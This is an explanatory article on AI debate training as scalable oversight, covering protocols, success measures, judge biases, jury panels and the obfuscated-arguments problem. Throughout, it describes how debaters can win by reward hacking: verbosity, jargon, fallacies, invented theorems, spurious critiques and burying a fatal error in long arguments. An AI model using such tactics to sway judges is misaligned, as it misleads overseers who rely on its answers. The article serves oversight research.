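# How best-of-N selection and self-play shape argument styles in AI debate training

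## What debate training is and how its success is measured

Debate training teaches language models by having them argue in front of a judge. One model defends an answer to a question, a second model (often a copy of the first) attacks that answer or defends a different one, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training rewards the winner, which makes the models more likely to argue in ways that win. The judge can be a person, but in most training experiments it is another language model, usually a weaker one. Debate training is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor could not check alone.

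The reward comes from the judge's verdict, so a model can earn it with a sound argument, but also with length alone or an objection to an error that does not exist, if the judge is swayed by these.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

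"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has not needed a full list of both places' merits or had to think of the passport problem unaided. The debate has followed one of many possible lines of argument, and the judge's reason for trusting the outcome is that a strong opponent would have taken a better line if one existed.

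A second example shows how debate can help a weak judge settle a question far beyond its own ability. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and the judge cannot count them. She must also state the count for each half of the range, and if her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. Bob picks a false half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Alice therefore loses to a competent Bob if her total is false, but not if her counts are honest.

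Ordinary questions do not divide so neatly, and for them the proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, a debater who lies to a competent opponent loses, and a debater who trains to win learns to stop lying. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would then prevail at every Nash equilibrium of the game (every pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone), and that training could get close to such an equilibrium. They said that whether the assumption holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. They also raised one of the main worries about it, which is that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that changes the judge's mind.

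In the 2018 game, neither agent has to lie, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. This rule matters for interpreting the later experiments.

### Reinforcement learning, self-play and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, each output receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Nobody needs to show the model a correct output, so the method appeals to people who want to train models on questions they cannot answer themselves. Best-of-N selection also favours high-scoring outputs, but it takes less compute and leaves the weights unchanged. The experimenter samples N outputs and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest.

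In self-play, the model's opponent is a copy of itself, or one model learns both opposing roles. This is useful because the difficulty adjusts to the model's skill. A weak debater faces a weak opponent, and as one improves, the other has to improve as well. Programs reached superhuman strength at Go and chess through self-play. Irving and colleagues compare debate to these games, describing the Go program AlphaZero as a debate model in which the rules of Go replace the human judge.

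In Go, the rules settle the score, and no player can change it by persuasion. A debate judge can make mistakes, and a model trained against the judge has an incentive to exploit them. This is called reward hacking, which Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define as exploiting weaknesses in a learned reward to score highly without doing better. For instance, if a judge favours long answers, the model will learn to write long answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, detects reward hacking by checking whether the judge's verdicts match the truth less well as training goes on. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the reward.) In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong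 optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the process prevents it. They suggest that an opponent who points out the trick could do so.

### Four ways to set up the game

In **assigned-side debate**, the experimenter takes two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and tells each debater which to defend. One debater must therefore argue for a falsehood, which the 2018 rules never required. The reward measures how far the judge leans towards the debater's side. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* used the judge's logit for the debater's answer minus its logit for the other answer (a logit is the raw score a language model gives a possible next word before converting scores into probabilities). *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) rewarded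 each speech with the judge's expected final confidence in that side, estimated by playing the debate out. In both cases, one model wrote the arguments for both sides.

In **proposer–critic debate**, the proposer works out its own answer and the critic argues that the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues, who call the two players Alice and Bob, ask the judge for eight independent verdicts on each debate. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of verdicts that accept its answer, and the critic receives 1 − *r*, so six acceptances out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critique over its word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess, and a player that fails to set out its hidden reasoning in the required format gets −1 instead of its usual reward. A single model plays both roles and learns from both, while the judge never changes. Some versions add a rebuttal, in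 which the proposer answers the critique and again earns *r*.

This arrangement restores the freedom of the 2018 rules to only one of the two debaters. The proposer may say what it believes, but the critic earns as much for defeating a correct answer as a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this, comparing the critic to a motivated defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. They would consider the protocol to be working correctly even if the critic lied, provided that the proposer's first answer was correct.

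*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. In consultancy, a single advocate, the consultant, argues without an opponent for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time. Where researchers train consultants, the reward is again the judge's confidence in the assigned answer. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's outputs supply the reward. Raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is, and consultancy makes that danger explicit by instructing the model to defend false answers.

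A debate judge also benefits from seeing two cases instead of one. To separate that benefit from the value of rebuttal, Arnesen and colleagues added *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads arguments from two consultants who haven't seen each other's. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy should come from the debaters answering each other.

**Proposer-only training** removes the critic from proposer–critic debate, leaving a model that answers a question and a judge that accepts or rejects the answer. The reward is still *r*. This is ordinary RLAIF, and it is the right baseline for testing whether a critic is worth adding. Some authors also call it consultancy, which is confusing because a consultant doesn't pick its own answer, so training can only make it more convincing, whereas a proposer does and can learn to be right more often.

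### Three measures of success

*Win rate* is how often the judge decides for a given debater. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compute it as the fraction of questions on which the judge picks that debater's answer. They then have the two debaters swap sides and average the results, since some answers are easier to defend than others. Win rate can be computed without an answer key, but it is only informative with a suitable opponent, because in an assigned-side debate a model that plays its own copy wins half the time however good it is. Researchers therefore run tournaments between different models or different stages of training, and often convert the results to Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), so a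 lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of debates.

*Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's verdict matches the correct answer. In assigned-side experiments, researchers usually measure it on debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side has a more skilled debater. In consultancy, a consultant who always persuades the judge has a 100% win rate, but the judge's accuracy is exactly 50% because half of the assigned answers are wrong.

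*Proposer accuracy* is how often the proposer's own answer is correct, regardless of what the judge decides. It isn't meaningful in assigned-side debate or consultancy, where the experimenter chooses the answers.

The three need not rise and fall together, as the following invented figures show. A proposer answers 100 questions before training and another 100 after it, each time against a critic that is also learning.

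| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 70 |
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 54 | 35 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 10 | 0 |
| **Proposer accuracy** | 60% | 70% |
| **Judge accuracy** | 84% | 65% |
| **Proposer win rate** | 64% | 35% |

Before training, the judge is right about 84 answers, accepting 54 correct ones and rejecting 30 wrong ones. After training, it is right about 65, because the critic has learned to persuade it to reject half the correct answers. The proposer now gets ten more questions right, but anyone who looked only at the verdicts would think the training had failed.

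The proposer can still learn from a judge that has become much too harsh, because correct answers are still more likely to be accepted than wrong ones. Before training, a correct answer has a 90% chance of acceptance and a wrong one 25%. Afterwards, the chances are 50% and zero, and reinforcement learning works on the difference between them. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, argues more generally that the judge only has to be informative on average, like an imperfect reward model in ordinary training. Win rate and answer quality can also diverge in the other direction. If a proposer has learned to flatter its judge, its win rate will rise while its answers get worse.

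Kenton and colleagues track the judge's performance with a slightly different statistic, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they have no relation to it. It is more reliable than plain accuracy when correct answers greatly outnumber wrong ones or the reverse. In the invented example, the coefficient falls from 0.66 to 0.48, so by their definition this proposer's training includes reward hacking by the critic.

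The right measure depends on the debate's purpose. If people will read debates to reach decisions, judge accuracy matters most. If debate serves only as a training signal, proposer accuracy matters most, because after training users see only the proposer's first answer, without a critic or judge. Irving and colleagues described that use in 2018, and both Arcadia Alignment and the DeepMind team have it in mind when they make proposer accuracy the target. Measuring either kind of accuracy requires known correct answers, but debate training is wanted for questions that lack them. On such questions, a developer who saw the win rate rise would have no direct way to tell why. Experimenters therefore use mathematics, code or reading comprehension, where correct answers exist, and keep those answers out of the reward.

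### The hidden story

To study weak judges and strong debaters, researchers also need to give the debaters an advantage over the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested giving them more information instead of better reasoning, and tried this on a toy task in which the debaters saw a handwritten digit and the judge saw at most six of its pixels. Several later experiments do the same with text, using QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages.

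The debaters can read the story, but the judge learns about it only from what they write and quote. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters, and chose fiction so that general knowledge would be little help. They took questions from the HARD subset, which most annotators answered wrongly with only 45 seconds to search the story, but which all annotators with unlimited time answered correctly. Each question keeps two of its four options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Michael and colleagues let each debater quote up to 250 characters per turn, so the two debaters together could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Khan and colleagues used software to mark quotations that exactly matched the story as verified, and told the judge to trust only those.

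Verification rules out invented quotations but not selective ones. In a sample debate from Arnesen and colleagues, two debaters disagree about why a family is travelling together. One says the family members are missionaries and quotes a character's plan to build up a community with plenty of babies. The other says the family is after money and quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. A reader of the story could settle this by checking the surrounding pages, but the judge has to decide which debater describes them honestly.

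The design has limitations. Judges can sometimes beat chance without the story. Khan and colleagues' human judges picked the right answer 60% of the time from the question and options alone, so a debate result means little without that baseline. A judge that lacks a document also differs from one that has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning, and the second case is closer to what people will face with systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic acknowledged this difference in 2023 but chose the hidden story because it was more likely to work with the models of the day. And because the experimenter supplies both answers, these experiments can measure whether a judge picks the right side more often, but not whether a model has learned to give better answers of its own. To study that, researchers had to let the models choose what to defend, then ask when training to win under each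 protocol improves answers and when it only improves persuasion.

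## Argument features that judges reward regardless of correctness

Training debaters to win can only reinforce the argument features that judges respond to. Some of these features, such as accurate quotation, usually lead the judge to favour the side that is right. An argument style is exploitable when it raises a side's chance of winning whether or not that side is right.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and padding an answer raises either rate by ten percentage points. Being correct then raises a proposer's chance of acceptance by 40 points, and padding raises it by ten. A proposer that can solve the question gains from doing both. If it cannot solve the question, padding is the only way it can improve its chance.

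A feature can also predict correctness at first and stop predicting it during training. Before training, an answer may be long because the model has checked more of its work. Once length earns reward, the model can add words without checking anything. A developer who finds that long answers tend to be correct therefore can't assume that this will still be true after training. A better test is to rewrite an argument in a different style, keep its conclusion the same, and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

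### Changing the style and keeping the conclusion

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran this test on 369 people. Each participant read one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and participants earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit. A language model wrote all the speeches. The experimenters then had it rewrite one side's arguments and rebuttals in a chosen style and left the other side's unchanged. The style helped the correct side in half of the rewritten debates and the incorrect side in the other half, which let the experimenters separate the effect of style from the effect of correctness.

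The experiment tested four styles: verbosity, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies (such as straw men and false dilemmas), and anchoring, which relies on people's tendency to give too much weight to what they read first. There were 68 debates across four stories, with two versions of each combination and one plain debate per story.

Across the four styles, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues define the shift as half the difference between how often people chose a side when it used the style and how often they chose it when its opponent did. Moving the style from one side to the other therefore changed a side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points.

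| Style | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The experiment is good evidence that style influences human judges, but it provides little evidence about which style influences them most, because every interval for a single style includes zero. The verbosity figure is also hard to interpret because the wordier speeches contained an additional supporting reason, and some participants may have responded to that reason instead of the length.

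Liu and colleagues also screened the rewritten debates before showing them to people. Six language models judged each debate, and it entered the study only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the style and none changed away from it. They regenerated any debate that failed. The 8.6 points therefore describe arguments that had already swayed at least one model, and an unscreened sample might show a smaller effect. Screened arguments are arguably the relevant ones for debate training, though, because the training also selects whatever moves a model judge. The experimenters told the model which style to use, so the study doesn't show whether training would produce these styles unprompted.

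The 88 participants who correctly identified the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. But they were asked which side was biased after they gave their verdicts, and people who have just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased. Only 30% of participants identified the right side, and only 11% named the right style.

Some judges also relied on a feature that did correlate with the correct answer. Among the 242 participants who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on matters such as motive or opportunity.

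### Length and position with model judges

Model judges have similar weaknesses. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found strong length and position biases in judges including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. They controlled for length by limiting every transcript to 900 words. Over three rounds, each debater had 150 words per speech and a lone consultant had 300, so the judge read the same amount in debate and consultancy.

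Newer and larger judges are less biased by response order and padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports tests on LLMBar, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two responses to an instruction. Verdicts from the very small model Qwen3-1.7B flipped with the order of the responses at a rate of 0.320, compared with 0.117 to 0.147 for several models from the Chinese developer MiniMax. A measure of verbosity bias, based on adding a fixed string of innocuous padding, was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The tests used single responses rather than debates, but the results for weak models still matter here because debate is meant for judges that are weaker than the debaters.

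Khan and colleagues dealt with position bias by having the judge read every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time, so that neither debater gains from the bias. However, swapping does not make the judge pay more attention to the arguments. A judge that always chose whoever came first would score every debate as a draw and provide no signal.

Swapping is possible because the experimenter controls the order. Nobody can swap the debaters' wording in the same way, and even the order is fixed when one debater replies to the other within a round, because the reply makes no sense if it comes first. (Speaking last can be an advantage in itself.)

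Order seems to affect people too. In the detective study, participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke second. But Liu and colleagues kept the speaking order fixed within each story, with the culprit's accuser opening in two stories and the innocent suspect's accuser opening in the other two. With only four stories, it is hard to tell whether participants favored the first speaker or the stories differed in difficulty.

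### Borrowed authority and invented evidence

If jargon persuades judges, it does so by making the debater sound like an expert. A debater can also claim authority by citing a theorem, paper or passage that the judge cannot look up. The detective study does not measure how such claims to authority affect judges. Liu and colleagues forbade their debaters from making up facts and did not vary how confident a side sounded.

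Debate designers have mostly tried to remove the judge's discretion over cited results. In their mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore persuasive language and warn it that Alice, the proposer, might cite results that do not exist. Solutions may use standard undergraduate facts without proof, but the judge must mark a solution wrong if it relies on an advanced theorem or a paper without proving the result in full. This rule blocks invented citations, but a correct solution that cites a real advanced theorem without proving it also fails. The judge must still decide which results count as standard, so debaters have some room to persuade it.

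The quotation checks in the hidden-story experiments are a stronger safeguard because no argument can change their outcome, but they work only when there is a text to check quotations against.

### Agreeing with the judge

Debaters can also win by defending whatever the judge already believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models to choose a side on 145 moral and opinion questions. Each model first read a description of the judge, written so that the judge's likely view conflicted with the model's own. The models tended to choose the judge's side.

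The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such views and was instructed to be objective. The experiment therefore shows what the models expected to work, and they may have been wrong. They were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already held. Yet GPT-5-chat, a different model that compared pairs of their arguments for quality, preferred the less persuasive arguments that went against the writer's own position, especially for clarity and relevance. Since the questions had no correct answers, the study cannot connect either result to accuracy.

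A judge may also be too ready to agree with the proposer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes accepting a wrong answer from rejecting a correct one. In 14 of 20 conditions, wrongly accepted answers made up at least 70% of the judge's errors. The errors were more evenly split when Qwen3.5-35B was paired with the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

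Training works on differences in reward, so a judge that was equally lenient with every answer would teach a model nothing. Leniency becomes dangerous when some kinds of wording make acceptance more likely than others. A model that trains on its own verdicts is especially vulnerable to this. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that such training wrongly assumes that a model's verdict on an answer it is shown tracks whether the answer is correct.

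### Human and model judges compared

Researchers often use model judges as a cheaper substitute for people, so it matters whether the two respond to debate in the same way. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments and collected more than 75,000 verdicts from language models. The debates were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges lacked expertise, but no text was hidden from them.

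About half of the participants in each condition began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will readily believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Each judge chose between the two statements before and after reading the arguments.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain. With a lone consultant, accuracy didn't really change (51.3% to 48.8%), but people became more confident.

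Results varied by model. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. Claude's drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and three other commercial models did not change significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The contrast in the paper's title partly reflects different starting points. The commercial models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so they began far ahead of the human participants and had less to gain. Even after its accuracy declined, Claude Sonnet 4 was right more often than people. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed model judges to hold either a true or a false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at about 51%. Some of the judges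 may have been role-playing, because the instructions told them to answer from their assigned perspective but also to change their minds if given strong reasons.

The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 also show how a lone advocate gains ground:

| Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
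| False | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

The consultant corrected some judges who were wrong but misled more who were right. Debate instead pushed each group further towards its initial belief, so having an opponent made these judges less likely to be talked out of a correct answer but also less likely to abandon a wrong one.

In the older experiments by Khan and colleagues, where the judge could not read the story, human judges also resisted a lone consultant better than model judges did, answering correctly 78% of the time compared with 54%. Results with model judges may therefore exaggerate some dangers of debate training with human judges and miss others.

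### Random error and systematic error

No judge is always right, but training can cope with a good deal of error if the error is random. Suppose an answer would earn an average reward of *r* from a judge that is otherwise consistent, and the judge now flips its verdict by accident with probability *e*. The new average reward is

(1 − *e*)*r* + *e*(1 − *r*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*r*.

If *e* is 10%, the gap between any two answers shrinks by 20%. The better answer still earns more, so training becomes slower and noisier without changing direction. Asking for more verdicts reduces the noise.

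If a judge prefers long answers, any model that writes at length can earn reward for it on question after question. Reinforcement learning finds features that reliably earn reward, whether the judge's preference is for length or for truth.

More verdicts do not help either when a misleading style makes each one more likely to be wrong than right. If 11 independent verdicts each have a 70% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right 92% of the time. If the style lowers that chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 25% of the time, which is worse than a single verdict.

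This limits the value of sampling one model repeatedly, as Kenton and colleagues do when they average eight verdicts per debate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates the correlation between errors within panels made up of a single model, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always coinciding). On LLMBar, it was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the usual formula for correlated samples, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), eight verdicts carry about as much information as 1.05 independent ones at a correlation of 0.95, and about as much as 1.4 at 0.7. Some of this correlation must come from hard questions, which a debater can't necessarily exploit, but repeated sampling still removes much less error than the number of verdicts suggests.

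### What a panel of judges can fix

One remedy is to use judges with different weaknesses. If one favours jargon and another distrusts it, a debater gains less from using it. So far, panels of different language models have not been independent enough for this. *SLMJury* (2026) tests how well small models judge whether answers are correct. The best of its ten three-judge panels reached 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 cases in which a judging model called Jev was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, repeated the mistake in 82 of them.

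Human panels look more promising. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues grouped the verdicts of people who had read debates. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

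The same methods did not significantly improve panels of Claude Sonnet 4, and a panel of seven did no better than a panel of three. Before the debate, the researchers had given half of the panels a majority with a false belief, so voting could help only if the debate changed minds. When three copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels that started with a correct majority abandoned the correct answer.

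Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In the mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer less often (11.1%) than a wrong one (27.8%). But Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed judges different demographic personas, so it isn't clear whether the models or the personas made the difference. They did not test mixed panels with simple voting, which would take the least compute in training.

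All of these figures are averages, which can mislead if a debater gets to choose which question the judge decides. In the 2018 prime-counting example, the debaters divide one large claim until the judge has only one small question to decide. If there are 10,000 such questions and the judge is right about 99% of them, the judge gets 100 wrong. Asking again will correct most of these errors if they are random, but if the judge always gets the same 100 wrong, a dishonest debater only needs to steer the debate to one of them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point for debate. In its setup, human judgments are at the ends of a branching computation much like this one.

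According to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), systematic judge errors could allow a dishonest debater to win, and a diverse jury may reduce that risk. A jury whose members share a bias would not reduce it, however large the jury was. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a jury must be reliable even on the worst claim a debater could steer the debate towards, which is a much stricter test than average accuracy. The 2026 panel experiments do not apply that test, because their debaters defended fixed statements and could not choose which claim to contest.

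Diversity can also come from showing one judge different views of the same input. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, which builds on the 2018 digit experiment, increased the agents' capability while keeping the judge fixed. Accuracy fell with a single consultant but stayed flat in debate. However, combining the same judge's verdicts over random masks of the image did almost as well as debate. This suggests that much of the opponent's contribution in that setting was to keep the judge from relying on a single, carefully chosen view.

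## When an opponent can expose a misleading argument

A misleading claim is rewarded whenever the judge believes it, but when there is an opponent, the judge must still believe it after hearing the best reply the opponent can find. In the invented example below, a proposer can submit either a correct solution to a maths problem or a wrong one that cites a nonexistent theorem.

| Invented example | Judge's score with no critique | Judge's score after the strongest critique |
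|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Wrong solution citing an invented theorem | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Proposer-only training would reinforce the wrong solution, because it scores 0.80 and the correct one scores 0.70. With a good critic, the correct solution scores 0.60 and the wrong one 0.15, so training would reinforce the correct one. The judge only has to recognise the problem once the critic has pointed it out, even though it is no better at spotting invented theorems by itself.

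### The max–min objective

For a question *q*, let *J*(*q*, *a*, *c*) be the score that the judge gives answer *a* after reading critique *c*. The critic looks for the critique that makes this score as low as possible, so the proposer does best with the answer whose lowest score is highest. Its objective is

max over *a* of [min over *c* of *J*(*q*, *a*, *c*)].

Irving and colleagues describe the same change in terms of logic. An agent that trains alone against a judge needs to find one argument *x* that the judge accepts. Once an opponent can reply, the agent needs an *x* that the judge accepts whatever reply *y* follows. They proved that if the turns continue for long enough, perfect debaters can lead a judge with limited computing power to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the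 problem, however long it takes. The proof allows the debaters unlimited computing power, which a real critic does not have.

In practice, the minimum depends on how damaging a critique the critic can find. If the critic overlooks the invented theorem, the wrong solution stays at 0.80 and wins. Best-of-N selection can strengthen the search by sampling several critiques and keeping the most damaging one. The result also depends on how the judge reacts to critiques. If a spurious critique could lower the correct solution to 0.10, the max–min objective would favour the wrong one at 0.15.

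### When style cancels out

If both sides use the same misleading style, it may make no difference to the verdict. A simple model, meant as an illustration and not fitted to any data, shows when this holds. Let the judge's log-odds of choosing the true side be

*a* + *b*(*s*_true − *s*_false).

Here *a* is the advantage the true side gets from being right, *s* is the amount of persuasive style on each side, and *b* is how strongly the judge responds to style. Log-odds of *x* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), so log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%. The table sets *b* to 1.

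| Case | *a* | *s*_true − *s*_false | True side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal style | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Only the false side adds 1.5 of style | 1 | −1.5 | 38% |
| Both sides add 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Both sides add so much rhetoric that it drowns the evidence | 0.2 | 0 | 55% |

In symmetric self-play, both sides can use any style the model learns. Each side gains from adding style whatever its opponent does, so both add it, and the judge is right as often as before.

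Win rates against an earlier version of the model would still rise, but judge accuracy in self-play would stay at 73%. A debater with an extra 1.5 of style beats one without it 92% of the time when defending the truth and 62% of the time when defending a falsehood, or 77% on average.

Style cancels completely only if the two sides have equal amounts of it in each debate, not just on average. Suppose the true side has the extra 1.5 in half of the debates and the false side has it in the other half. The true side then wins 92% of the time when it has more style and 38% when it has less, which averages 65%.

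Some styles also suit one side better. A debater defending a wrong answer about a story may gain from staying vague, whereas its opponent would give up its best evidence by doing the same. Under a word limit, emphasis leaves less room for evidence, which can lower *a*. Training can also raise *a* if debaters learn to find better evidence. If *a* is 2 and both sides are equal in style, the true side would win 88% of debates.

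### Unequal roles and the last word

Proposer–critic debate lacks this symmetry even when one model plays both roles. The proposer writes solutions and the critic writes objections, so the critic may have tricks, such as confidently announcing a fatal error, for which the proposer has no equivalent. The critic also earns reward only when the answer is rejected, so a spurious critique is its only chance of reward when the answer is correct.

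If the debate ends with the critique, nobody tests the critique. A rebuttal lets the proposer expose a spurious objection, which adds another maximum to the objective, but then the rebuttal goes unanswered. In the holiday example from 2018, the debate continues until one agent resigns because it does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind. With a fixed number of turns, one agent always speaks last, and some critics have learned to exploit that position during reinforcement learning.

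Carro and colleagues (2025) measured the advantage of speaking second in debates on moral and opinion questions. Each debater made three speeches of about 200 words, and the second debater could read the first one's latest speech before replying. The debaters were four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and each pairing produced 290 verdicts. The second debater won significantly more than half the verdicts in every pairing except o3 against Gemini.

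Having the last word may not fully explain the second speakers' advantage. The first speaker also chose which side to defend, often to suit the judge described to it rather than the real one. The real judge favoured the same side of a question in about 86% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. If first speakers tended to choose the side this judge did not favour, second speakers would have won more often even without the last word.

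Simultaneous debate removes the difference between the roles. Both debaters write each round's speech without seeing the other's, so each has a final speech that the other never answers. The drawback is that every reply comes a round later.

### Arguing against a model's own belief

Even under identical rules, a model may argue better for one side than for the other. To find out what four models believed, Carro and colleagues asked each one 300 questions five times, then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which all four stayed consistent. In simultaneous debates, all four models had an advantage when defending their own view.

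If models usually believe the right answer, this would increase *a* in the model above, because the debater defending the truth would tend to argue better, but a falsehood that a model believes would get the same advantage. The judge may also have favoured debaters who defended their own views because it shared those views, not because they argued better. It chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts on simultaneous debates, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its own beliefs played a substantial part.

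GPT-5-chat's preference for arguments that went against the writer's own view fits this explanation. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one does not hold takes effort and produces more elaborate text, as lying does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to language models. If it does, a judge told to reward clear and well-supported arguments could favour those their writer does not believe.

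### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault, so the opponent cannot expose the error.

The problem came up in debates between people about physics questions. The researchers accepted as judges only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. In early debates, dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and changed what they meant by ambiguous words. The researchers responded by making debaters state explicit claims, sending one disputed claim to the next round, and allowing cross-examination. Even then, dishonest debaters could often build arguments whose fatal error was very hard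 to locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied.

The dishonest debater does not need to know where the error is either. To defend a false claim F, it picks a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The error is in the first assertion if A is false and in the second if A is true. The debater then supports each assertion in the same way, which doubles the number of assertions while leaving only one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and an opponent who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

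For example, a quick test can show that a large number has factors without revealing them, and for some numbers nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number has no factor below some value *X* and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The prime-counting example from 2018 has the same weakness, because Bob can choose the half with the false count only if he can work out the counts himself.

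This problem can arise even if the judge is unbiased. The judge can't solve it by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can be just as long. Two of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments had around 30 claims each when less than half complete, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can say that an honest argument must contain an error somewhere, which is the same objection an honest opponent makes to an obfuscated argument. A judge who accepts this objection will reject correct arguments, but dismissing it lets obfuscated ones win.

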